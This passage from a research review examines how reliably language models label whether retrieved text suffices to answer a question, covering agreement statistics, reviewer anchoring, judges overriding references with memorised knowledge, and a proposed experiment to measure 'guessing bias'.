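| 2WikiMultihopQA | 87.8% | 85.9% | 89.3% |
| MuSiQue-Ans | 64.9% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| MuSiQue-Full | 59.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| BBC | 63.9% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| Yelp | 61.8% | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Reddit | 59.5% | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| QA2 | 67.9% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| BanditQA | 80.7% | 81.8% | 83.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% |

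The direct prompt did well on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where the labeller mostly has to check whether a few specific facts are present. It did much worse on MuSiQue, whose questions chain two to four facts. It was also weak on the BBC, Yelp and Reddit sets, which contain generated questions such as "Why was the student late to college yesterday?" To label these, the model has to detect when a question has a premise that the text doesn't support.

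MuSiQue-Full contains about as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones. With an even split, an accuracy of 59.5% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.19. Mistakes in the gold labels can't explain such low agreement, because if a tenth of them were wrong, correcting them could raise the accuracy by at most ten points.

It is unclear how much of the drop from 93% comes from the change of data, because the labelling model and the source of the gold labels also changed. For the benchmarks of multi-step questions, Jain and Garimella created the insufficient cases by deleting supporting passages. Nobody reread each shortened context to confirm the label, whereas Joren and colleagues did check each of their 115 cases this way. Still, the results show that an evaluator can't assume an agreement rate from one benchmark will hold on another, even with the same prompt.

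For most of these sets, one cannot tell from accuracy which kind of error the model made. FaithEval is an exception because Jain and Garimella used only its unanswerable questions, so every error is a false "sufficient" label and the false-sufficient rate is 100% minus the accuracy. GPT-4o's rate was 21.9% with the direct prompt, which is above the upper end of the interval for Gemini in the 115-case test. The rate was 31.0% for the answer-first procedure and 42.4% for identify-then-verify under its default, lenient criterion.

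### Errors and differences of definition

Jain and Garimella's stricter instructions cut the false-sufficient rate of identify-then-verify on FaithEval from 42.4% to 9.8%. The method was 20 points less accurate than the direct prompt under the lenient criterion, but 12 points more accurate under the strict one.

FaithEval alone can't show that the strict criterion is better, because a labeller that called every context insufficient would get a perfect score on it. SQuAD 2.0 is a fairer test because it also contains answerable questions. The strict criterion raised accuracy there from 69.5% to 84.1%, so it did more than push every label towards "insufficient".

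One of the disputed FaithEval cases asks what teachers are at high risk of. FaithEval deleted a sentence about occupational burnout and labelled the remaining text insufficient because it no longer supported the original answer. But the text still describes the occupational hazards that teachers face, including occupational stress, so GPT-4o called it sufficient. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, a context needs to support only some plausible answer, not necessarily the original one, and "stress" is arguably plausible.

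In the Metallica case, the model read the text correctly both times, and its two labels differed only on whether the year's earnings count as earnings from the tour. People could reasonably disagree about that too. By contrast, GPT-4o's inference about who owns the rail lines in Victoria is an error under Joren and colleagues' definition, which does not allow a labeller to invent links between facts.

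Newer models can be stricter than human annotators. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast to judge whether sources supported the claims in AI search results. Two annotators agreed on 87.8% of a shared set of 49 claims, then each labelled more claims alone. The models agreed with the first annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of that annotator's sample, and agreed with the second more often. GPT-5.2 objected to 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, probably because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

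Evaluators therefore need to settle the criterion before they measure agreement, and give the same one to the people and the model.

### Agreement on the parts of a question

A yes-or-no label also doesn't show when the context answers only part of the question. Joren and colleagues would label such a context insufficient. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot that scored each part separately. In one scenario, a person moving to Britain asks whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the reference material covers the first and third parts but not what the payment entitles them to. Its statement that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder could lead a model to add that care is free for everyone.

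The pilot had five scenarios with six versions of the material each, making 30 cases with 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts in total. Mohammadi decided which parts the material would cover when writing the cases, so no model labelled them. The agreement figures are for Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the responses. They are still relevant to sufficiency labels, because the judge has to decide what the material does and doesn't support.

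Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 itself and Llama 3.1 8B, with five responses from each per case. When given the material without instructions on how to use it, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama did so for 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and point out gaps reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. Most of the remaining failures were subtler, such as turning the material's statement that "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no".

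Mohammadi then checked the judge by labelling three random samples by hand without seeing its verdicts. Each sample had ten responses, or 30 parts.

| Round | Rules for the labels | Judge | Parts agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No category for a correct answer with an unsupported addition | Haiku 4.5 | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | That category added | Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Rules added for borderline wording | Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
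| 3 | Same rules and responses | Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Both disagreements in the first round were over answers that added an unsupported claim to a correct response, so Mohammadi created a category for such answers. Agreement then fell sharply. Mohammadi reread the twelve disagreements from the second round and attributed five to human error and three to added claims that the judge had clearly missed. The other four were borderline. In the third round, most disagreements were over parts that Mohammadi had marked as containing an added claim and the judge had not. The judge had missed some of these claims, but in other cases Mohammadi had objected to a close paraphrase.

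With 30 parts per round, the recovery from 0.45 to 0.52 could easily be chance. The fall from 28 agreements to 18 is less likely to be chance, although the samples differed as well as the rules. It was easy for both Mohammadi and the judge to tell whether the model had answered, but hard to tell whether an answer went slightly beyond the material. Kappa was high in the first round because the rules didn't require that second judgement.

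The choice of judge also affected which tested model looked better. Mohammadi scored each model by the share of parts it handled correctly, either by answering from the material alone or by withholding an answer where there was a gap. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Haiku scored 0.54 and Llama 0.44 when Haiku was the judge, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.01 to 0.19. Haiku's apparent advantage disappeared when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses. Haiku then scored 0.30 and Llama 0.32, and the interval ran from −0.11 to 0.08.

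Sonnet found more added claims in both models' responses. The share of covered parts with such a claim rose from 25% to 56% for Haiku and from 26% to 41% for Llama. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own responses, but the two models write differently, and Mohammadi could not separate self-preference from general leniency. The pilot is small, one person wrote the cases, the rules and the hand labels, and both judges come from Anthropic. The result is fragile because the first interval only just excluded zero, but it shows that a comparison can depend on which model judges it.

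Mohammadi also tried the faithfulness score from the RAGAS toolkit, a standard automatic measure of the share of a response's statements that the context supports. All 20 hand-checked responses scored below perfect, including five that Mohammadi considered clean. The measure counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so it penalises the model for abstaining.

### Labels from experts

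In specialised fields, an outsider may not recognise that a technical passage answers a question. *PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) therefore took questions from peer reviews of scientific papers and had each paper's authors decide whether the final version answered them. Its test of answerability used 383 answerable questions and 112 unanswerable ones. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, had to answer from the paper or respond "No Answer".

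Each model either answered too often (Mistral 7B and Command-R) or abstained too often (the Llama and GPT models). If an evaluator had used these responses as labels, the errors would have made the benchmark look more answerable or less, depending on the model.

All the models had much lower precision on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Part of this gap arises because there were only 112 unanswerable questions, compared with 383 answerable ones. A model that classified 80% of each group correctly would identify about 90 of the unanswerable questions, but it would also mislabel about 77 answerable ones as unanswerable. Only 54% of its "unanswerable" labels would then be right, compared with 93% of its "answerable" labels.

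Expert labels also have a weakness, because a paper's authors know more than they wrote in it. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that some of the authors' written answers included information missing from the paper. In a sample of 80 low-scoring model responses, they traced 10 of the low scores to reference answers that the marked evidence did not support. An author who remembers running an experiment may think the paper explains it, much as a language model may fill a gap with stored knowledge.

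In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent sort questions about medical research into four categories based on the abstracts supplied with them. The findings could be compatible, appear to conflict because the study conditions differed, really conflict, or be insufficient to establish the relationship in question. Two domain reviewers then checked 5,000 items to see whether the category was correct, the answer matched the question, and the answer was supported. Both reviewers approved 4,165 items (83.3%) on all three criteria.

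The reviewers gave the same verdict on the category for 4,418 items, or 88.4%, and disagreed on 582. At least 4,165 of the shared verdicts were approvals, so at most 253 were shared rejections. These counts limit kappa to about 0.4, much lower than the raw agreement. The reviewers usually agreed because both approved most items, and they were much less consistent about which proposals to reject.

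After a further filter by a language model, 481 of the 500 proposed "insufficient" items and 1,440 of the 1,500 "compatible" ones remained. Only 901 of 1,500 apparent conflicts and 780 of 1,500 real conflicts did. In the reviewers' view, the agent was therefore better at recognising missing evidence than at classifying disagreement. Whether a real conflict counts as answerable also depends on the definition. This benchmark expects a model to choose the better-supported conclusion, but Joren and colleagues count a contradictory context as insufficient.

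Zhang and colleagues then asked eight models to assign the categories. On average, the models labelled 76.7% of the insufficient items correctly and put the rest into a category that implies the abstracts address the question. GPT-6.1 Terra had the highest overall accuracy, 79.0%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model inside the agent that had proposed the labels, matched the confirmed category for only 61.7% of the questions when prompted directly. The same model can therefore give quite different labels depending on the procedure it is used in.

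### When reviewers see the model's label first

The biomedical reviewers checked labels that a model had proposed. This is quicker than labelling from scratch, but it may influence the result because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring). If reviewers accept a doubtful label because a model suggested it, the agreement rate rises even though the labels have not improved.

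In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and human judges decide whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an answer. TREC is a series of evaluations of search systems organised by the US standards agency NIST. Judging support is different from judging sufficiency, but it requires similar reading. For 22 topics, the human judges did not see GPT-4o's label. For another 14, they saw it first and could change it.

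| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Kappa (calculated) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Human "no support", GPT-4o "partial support" | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| Human "no support", GPT-4o "full support" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

The pattern is what we would expect if people anchored on GPT-4o's suggestions. Disagreements between "no support" and "partial support" became much rarer, while disagreements between "no support" and "full support" did not. People seem to have corrected GPT-4o when it was plainly wrong and accepted its suggestions in borderline cases. But the topics differed between the two conditions, so easier topics may explain some of the increase in agreement. The suggestions may also have helped people notice support they would have missed.

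To test that last possibility, another person reread 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human judge had disagreed, without help from a model. For the pairs originally labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first human 31%. Some first judges had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had marked full support where there was none, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that these judges relied on what they remembered about the topic, an error that evaluators also worry about in labelling models.

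The follow-up doesn't show how much anchoring there was, because it covered only disagreements. If a reviewer had accepted a wrong label from GPT-4o, the two would have agreed, and the follow-up would have left the case out. To find such errors, someone would have to relabel a random sample of the agreements as well.

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that checking a model's proposals often becomes rubber-stamping, especially under time pressure. Labelling without help also has limits, because people get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go. In Dietz's prototype, a person first marks or writes down the pieces of information that matter. A language model then tidies the wording and looks for those pieces in the systems' responses. The paper describes a working tool but reports no experiment comparing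 the resulting labels with those from other methods.

To judge answerability, a reviewer could list the facts a definite answer requires before seeing any label. In the *Home Alone* example, the list would include the director's name and country of birth. A reviewer who has listed the country of birth is less likely to accept a context that lacks it.

### Newer judges and agreement between models

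Current models agree closely with people on some related tasks. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface. Three models judged 126 runs, deciding whether the agent had completed its task and whether the evidence supported its result. They matched the human labels 88.1% to 92.1% of the time, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.87. The models rarely disagreed with people about whether the task was complete, but they disagreed more often about the evidence.

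Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models, including the leading ones of spring 2026, as judges of other models' responses. The results varied with the benchmark. On MT-Bench, which compares pairs of responses by human preference, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. On JudgeBench, where the labels concern objective correctness, it had a raw agreement of 96.4% and a kappa of 0.84. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

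Across all 21 models, raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Chance agreement probably explains only part of this gap. When computing raw agreement, Norman and colleagues left out cases that people had called a tie. If their kappa includes those cases, the two figures describe different samples. On RewardBench, where the correct response was equally likely to come first or second, the average gap was only about 10 points.

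Norman and colleagues also found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as judges, nearly always repeated their own verdicts, yet both tended to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Running a labelling model several times therefore won't reveal an error that it makes every time.

A second model may not reveal such an error either. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared three response judges, which agreed with one another on 89.4% of verdicts about answers and 92.3% of verdicts about abstention. Agreement with human annotations was lower, at 84%. In the TREC follow-up, Llama 3.1 405B also agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the first human judges. This may be because both models read more carefully than those judges, or because they make the same mistakes.

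*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* relied heavily on such checks. AI agents labelled whether the retrieved texts contained every fact in the reference answer, and found that 35 of 135 items lacked a full set of usable evidence. Other agents then tried to refute the proposed corrections and "insufficient" verdicts, and upheld all 37 that they checked. A program confirmed that every supporting quotation appeared in the text. However, the labelling agents had also seen the tested models' answers and the verdicts on them, so their labels were not independent of those models. A co-author tried to rate the responses, but later reported comprehension problems and said that they had skipped some items, which the exported file recorded as ratings. The study therefore has no valid figure for agreement with people.

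It matters whether models make the same mistake on the same cases. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tests for one such mistake by giving models short notes about a person that contain no evidence of, for instance, the person's occupation. It compares the labels models give when the note names a well-known figure with those they give when the name is invented.

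## Why a labelling model calls a question answerable when it can guess the answer

If a labelling model calls a note about a well-known figure sufficient more often than the same note with an invented name, it must be using something it learned in training. This is guessing bias, the tendency to call insufficient information sufficient because the model can supply the answer itself.

As a number, guessing bias is the difference between two false-sufficient rates:

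guessing bias = P(labelled sufficient | insufficient, guessable) − P(labelled sufficient | insufficient, not guessable)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". If a model wrongly accepts 30 of 100 cases it can guess and 10 of 100 cases it can't, its guessing bias is 20 percentage points. A model that wrongly accepted 30 of 100 in both groups would make more errors but have no guessing bias.

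The overall false-sufficient rate depends on the mix of questions:

false-sufficient rate = r + g × B

Here r is the rate for cases that are not guessable, g is the share of insufficient cases that are guessable, and B is the guessing bias. If r is 10% and B is 20 percentage points, the overall rate is 14% when a fifth of the insufficient cases are guessable and 26% when four fifths are. A labelling model that does well on obscure questions may therefore do much worse on popular ones.

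The formula subtracts the second rate because models also label insufficient contexts as sufficient when they can't guess the answer. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* describes a question about when the people who first brought slaves to New York reached the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. Two paragraphs establish that the people were the Dutch and the country was New Zealand, but neither gives the date. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gave a 0.98 probability that this information was sufficient, yet none of its ten attempts to answer was correct. It seems to have counted each relevant paragraph as progress towards an answer, even without the date.

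### Routes to a guess

The simplest route is recall, as with Chris Columbus's birthplace in the *Home Alone* question.

A model can guess the answer to a question with few possible answers, even without stored knowledge. Joren and colleagues give the example of asking which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie. A model that knows nothing about either band has an even chance of being right.

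A model may also guess the answer by assuming the case is typical. In a medical example from *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, a two-day-old boy is vomiting bile, has a swollen abdomen and has not passed his first stool. Hirschsprung disease, in which nerve cells are missing from part of the bowel, is a plausible diagnosis, but other obstructions can cause the same signs. From the history alone, Qwen3.5-9B put the probability that the information was sufficient at 0.96, but it named the disease in two of ten attempts. It named the disease in four of ten when it also had the X-ray, and in all ten once it had the biopsy that confirms the diagnosis.

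When a question takes several steps to answer, a model may find most of them in the text and fill in the rest from memory. One of Joren and colleagues' questions is who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, this is a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but the reader must work out that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Another question is which role an actress in *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so the model has to recall the role. Missing steps like these may be especially hard for a labelling model to detect, because nearly everything in its reasoning comes from the text.

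These examples come from a list of eight types of case in which the labelling model called the context insufficient but the response judge marked an answer correct. Five match the routes above: questions the model can answer closed-book, yes-or-no questions, other questions with few options, chains that lack a connection, and chains that lack a fact. In the sixth, the question is ambiguous and the model chooses the intended reading by chance.

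The other two types involve no guess. One covers mistakes by the labelling model or the response judge. The other covers questions that need too many steps, such as how many cyclists won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in one year. A model can answer that by cross-checking long lists of races and winners in the context, which counts as insufficient only because the definition allows at most four steps of inference. A correct answer from an "insufficient" context is therefore not always evidence of stored knowledge or luck.

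### How often models answer correctly anyway

Leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was labelled insufficient. Joren and colleagues believe that the models already knew most of these answers. GPT-4o, for example, answered 48.0% of their HotpotQA questions correctly without any context. They also report that, among questions the models could not answer without context, the models still answered many correctly when given insufficient context, so partial information and luck must contribute too.

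The figure is lower on the 115 cases that people labelled, where five models answered between 7.7% and 23.1% of the insufficient cases correctly. Label errors may not explain the gap, because the two sets contain different questions. But the labelling model could have raised the higher figure by calling sufficient contexts insufficient, which would add cases that models could answer by reading, or lowered it through a guessing bias, which would remove cases that models could answer by guessing.

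Suppose 100 contexts are insufficient and a tested model guesses 40 of the answers correctly. If the labelling model wrongly calls 20 of those 40 contexts sufficient and makes no other errors, 80 contexts are still labelled insufficient, and the tested model answers 20 of them correctly. Its measured rate of correct guesses is then 25% instead of 40%, which makes the questions look less guessable than they are.

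### When an attempt to answer becomes the label

The answer-first procedure produces labels with this confusion because it records a context as sufficient whenever the model answers. Joren and colleagues told models to rely solely on the supplied text, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still answered half of the cases that humans had labelled insufficient. Labels based on those responses would have had a false-sufficient rate of 50%, compared with about 7.5% when the same model labelled the contexts directly, with one worked example in its prompt.

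Gemini answered 9.6% of the insufficient cases correctly and 40.4% incorrectly. If evaluators counted a context as sufficient only when Gemini's answer was right, the false-sufficient rate would fall from 50% to 9.6%, but every remaining false-sufficient label would come from a correct guess. They would also label about 16% of the sufficient contexts insufficient, because Gemini answered those wrongly or abstained.

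Retrieved text, even the wrong text, can also make a model more willing to answer. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of the extra answers were justified, because many of the retrieved passages contained the information needed. But Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of text makes models more confident.

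A direct label can also depend on the model's ability to answer, since a model may work out the answer before deciding whether the context supports it. The prompt's wording may encourage this. For example, the prompt in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* asks whether the information is sufficient "for you to answer the task correctly". A model that already knows the answer should say yes even if the text doesn't contain it, so this prompt is unsuitable for an evaluator who wants to know what the text contains.

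### What happens when the reference contradicts memory

The most extensive controlled evidence on how stored knowledge affects model judgements comes from grading answers rather than labelling sufficiency. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 models as judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response was correct according to the reference, which should require almost no knowledge of the subject.

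The researchers replaced the reference answer with a wrong one, then paired each reference with responses giving either answer. For example, when a question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is Shere Khan and the replacement is Bing Russell. When Bing Russell is the reference, the judge should accept a response that names him and reject one that names Shere Khan.

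The researchers used questions from four datasets: Natural Questions, PopQA, SciQ and FreshQA. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same kind from the same dataset, such as a person for a person. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that fitted the question better than a random swap would. The researchers kept only replacements that conflicted with the judges' own beliefs.

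The effect was largest with random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Rejected a response that matched the swapped reference | Accepted the original answer despite the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 69.7% | 57.9% |
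| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 7.3% | 76.0% |

The two kinds of error have different implications for sufficiency labels. GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting responses that matched the reference, which means that it relied on its memory over the supplied material. Guessing bias is more like the other error, accepting the original answer without support from the reference, because in both cases the model uses its memory to fill a gap in the material. By this measure, GPT-4o was much less prone to the relevant error than its overall accuracy suggests, and the small reasoning model was much more prone to it.

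Lee and colleagues then tested whether the judges were simply bad at handling altered references. They took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. On Natural Questions, the gap in accuracy between original and swapped references almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer.

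Other comparisons also point to stored knowledge. Judges did worse when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. They did better on facts that change quickly, where their stored knowledge was probably weaker. If the same holds for sufficiency labels, guessing bias should be greatest for famous subjects and long-settled facts.

Some of the replacements were absurd, which may explain part of the effect. One random swap changed the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126, and a judge might reasonably have taken that for a typing error. The gaps were smaller with plausible swaps, but GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ still fell by 22 points, so absurdity can't be the whole explanation.

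Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in more capable judges. Several comparisons between smaller and larger models support this, but GPT-5 is a clear exception, falling by no more than 2.8 points on any dataset. The GPT-4o result is therefore a poor guide to how newer models will grade.

### Prompts that tell the judge to follow the reference

Lee and colleagues tried four remedies with GPT-4o as the judge: telling it to use only the reference, adding examples of swapped references, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they swapped the reference, so smaller numbers are better.

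| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct instruction helped everywhere, but most of the gap remained. Reasoning improved results with plausible swaps but worsened them with random swaps on three of the four datasets, all but PopQA. The researchers read 50 of the reasoning texts in which GPT-4o had switched from a right verdict to a wrong one. In all 50, it had explicitly overruled the reference with its own knowledge. For the Mowgli question, it wrote that the response repeated an "incorrect entity" and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

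The 50 texts show how reasoning can spoil a grade, but not how often, because the researchers chose cases where it had. A labelling prompt that asks for reasoning could lead to the same mistake. Reasoning may also help a labelling model notice a missing step, and these results don't show which effect is stronger, since GPT-4o was grading answers against a short reference.

### Reading a passage is harder than reading a reference

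*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about inferring from GPT-5's good results that newer models have largely solved the problem. The study tested GPT-5.2 and five open models on questions with passages that agreed with what each model believed, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. To identify these beliefs, the researchers questioned each model in several ways and kept only the beliefs it expressed consistently.

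Even when told to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its beliefs. The gap was largest for GPT-5.2, which scored about 31 percentage points lower on implausible passages than on ones that matched its beliefs. When the task was only to copy the relevant sentence, contradictions made little difference.

GPT-5.2 also had trouble ignoring a passage. When told to answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, but only 33.7% of the time if the passage contained a plausible contradiction. The model therefore mixes memory and passage even when told to use only one, rather than always preferring memory.

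Sun and colleagues also ran a small test of grading, with GPT-4o as the judge. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with people at an average kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the people. In one case, the question was whether one can treat a toothache at home, and the passage recommended motor oil. The reference answer was yes. A response agreed and repeated the advice, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The researchers infer that newer judges may have the same problem, but they tested GPT-5.2 only on answering questions. The GPT-5 results in Lee and colleagues' study suggest the inference doesn't hold for simple grading.

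Labelling sufficiency is probably more like answering from a passage than comparing two short answers, because the labelling model must search a text and combine what it finds. In both studies, the supplied material contradicts the model's beliefs, and the model might detect that conflict. But an insufficient context often just omits the needed fact, so nothing in it indicates that the model's guess came from somewhere else.

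### Judging whether the supplied statutes are enough

A test from Korean law is closer to a labelling model's task. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) gave models real questions from a legal advice service, along with all, some or none of the statutes needed to answer them. When models received none of the needed statutes, they were given others that courts often cite in similar cases. The models then had to choose which statute was still missing from four options, including one that said no further statute was needed. The benchmark has 279 such items, based on 22 consultations.

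| Model and setting | All statutes supplied | Some supplied | None supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3% | 65.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B, standard version | 32.7% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 87.8% | 65.4% | 71.5% |

More reasoning made both models better at recognising a complete set of statutes and worse at recognising an incomplete one. Partial information seems to have caused a problem of its own, not just a greater readiness to call any set complete. When none of the needed statutes was there, GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed and Qwen's fell by only three points, compared with ten points for partial sets.

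Jung and colleagues suggest that familiar terms in the supplied statutes prompt the model to recall the missing statutes. To test this, they inserted unrelated Chinese legal text before the question, expecting the extra context to suppress stored knowledge. For GPT-5 with low reasoning, accuracy on partial sets of statutes rose by up to 4.4%. Random strings made almost no difference, nor did the Chinese text when GPT-5 used minimal reasoning.

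This is weak evidence for guessing bias. The improvement was small, and irrelevant legal text might affect a model in other ways. A model that made an error on a partial set may also have chosen the wrong missing statute rather than treated the set as complete. The researchers didn't separate these errors or check which missing statutes each model could recall.

### An experiment that would measure the bias

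*When the Text Is Silent* comes close to a direct test by comparing well-known and invented names in short notes about people. No published study seems to have measured the full difference described in the definition for answerability labels on ordinary questions. Gemini falsely labelled only four of Joren and colleagues' 115 cases "sufficient", which is too few to estimate a difference between guessable and other cases.

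An experiment could do so by varying two things, whether the context contains the needed fact and whether the labelling model can guess the answer. Each letter below is the share of cases that the model labels sufficient:

| | Guessable | Not guessable |
|---|---|---|
| Needed fact present | A | B |
| Needed fact removed | C | D |

The guessing bias is C − D. The procedure would be:

1. Collect questions with sufficient contexts, and make a second version of each context without the needed fact.
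2. Have people read both versions to confirm that one is sufficient and the other is not.
3. Have the labelling model answer each question many times from the reduced context. Count a question as guessable if the share of correct answers is above a threshold fixed in advance.
4. In separate sessions, have the same model label both versions of every context, without access to its earlier answers.

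The top row is a control. If A is also higher than B, the model may be more lenient, or better at reading, when a topic is familiar. The difference (C − D) − (A − B) removes this effect, although it can mislead if the model already labels nearly every complete context correctly.

Guessable questions may differ from the rest in other ways, such as by being shorter or needing fewer steps. Researchers could match the two groups on such features. They could also replace the names throughout a question and its context with invented ones, which removes most ways of recalling the answer and leaves the structure of the text unchanged. This would not prevent lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, so those need a separate comparison.

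The experiment needs a fairly large sample. With 200 cases in each bottom cell and false-sufficient rates of 20% and 10%, the estimated bias would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* provides the nearest available figures on ordinary questions. It reports the correlation between a model's confidence that the information was sufficient and its success at answering, among cases with the same kind of evidence, such as the patient's history alone. Before any special training, the correlations for four models ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 on questions from medical licensing exams and from 0.03 to 0.19 on MuSiQue. So the models tended to call information sufficient when they could answer, at least in medicine. But the prompt had asked them to judge whether they could answer, and the averages include cases with complete evidence.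 The MuSiQue correlations may be low only because the models had little success at guessing, since they almost never answered correctly without the last paragraph in the chain.

### Rejecting fair inferences

A labelling model can also be too strict, calling a question unanswerable because the text doesn't state the answer outright. In the Korean test, the standard version of Qwen 3 30B recognised only 32.7% of the complete sets of statutes as complete. An abstention test labelled by such a model would count many answerable questions as unanswerable.

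Strict instructions may increase this error. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of whether quotations from clinical guidelines support a model's claims, tells its judge to use "no outside or world knowledge" and, if it can't decide between two verdicts, to choose the one that gives the claim less credit. The prompt limits this second rule to true toss-ups so that it doesn't become a general bias. Such a rule makes sense when an unsupported medical claim is the greater danger, but an equivalent rule for sufficiency labels would label doubtful cases "insufficient".

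No reader can do without outside knowledge altogether. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, therefore treat knowledge of the language as part of reading a document, and consider only knowledge of the world to be external. They checked whether documents supported the sentences in model-written summaries, and created a separate category for sentences that need both. With D for the document, E for external knowledge and s for the sentence, the category is

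D ⊭ s and (E ∪ D) ⊨ s

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and ⊭ means "does not imply". The document establishes the sentence only when combined with external knowledge.

In one example, a document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters six times. The document supports the summary only for readers who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. A golf fan would probably call the document sufficient to answer how many times Nicklaus had won the Masters, but someone else might not. About 9% of the summary sentences depended on background knowledge in this way, averaged over the models that wrote them.

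A labelling model knows nearly every subject as well as the golf fan knows golf, so it needs a rule for questions that depend on outside knowledge. Joren and colleagues' definition gives only a partial rule, because it accepts some common knowledge without defining its limits. Evaluators who want consistent labels could put these questions in a separate category, as Ding and colleagues do, and then decide how to score them.

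Newer models err in different directions. Under one prompt in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three datasets about whether it had enough information, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. An instruction to be stricter might improve Qwen3.5-9B's labels but worsen those of the other two models.

### When a reliable guess should count

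One can object that this is not a bias, because if a model reliably gives the right answer, a user may not care whether the answer came from the text or from memory. The ideal model that Joren and colleagues describe may use both.

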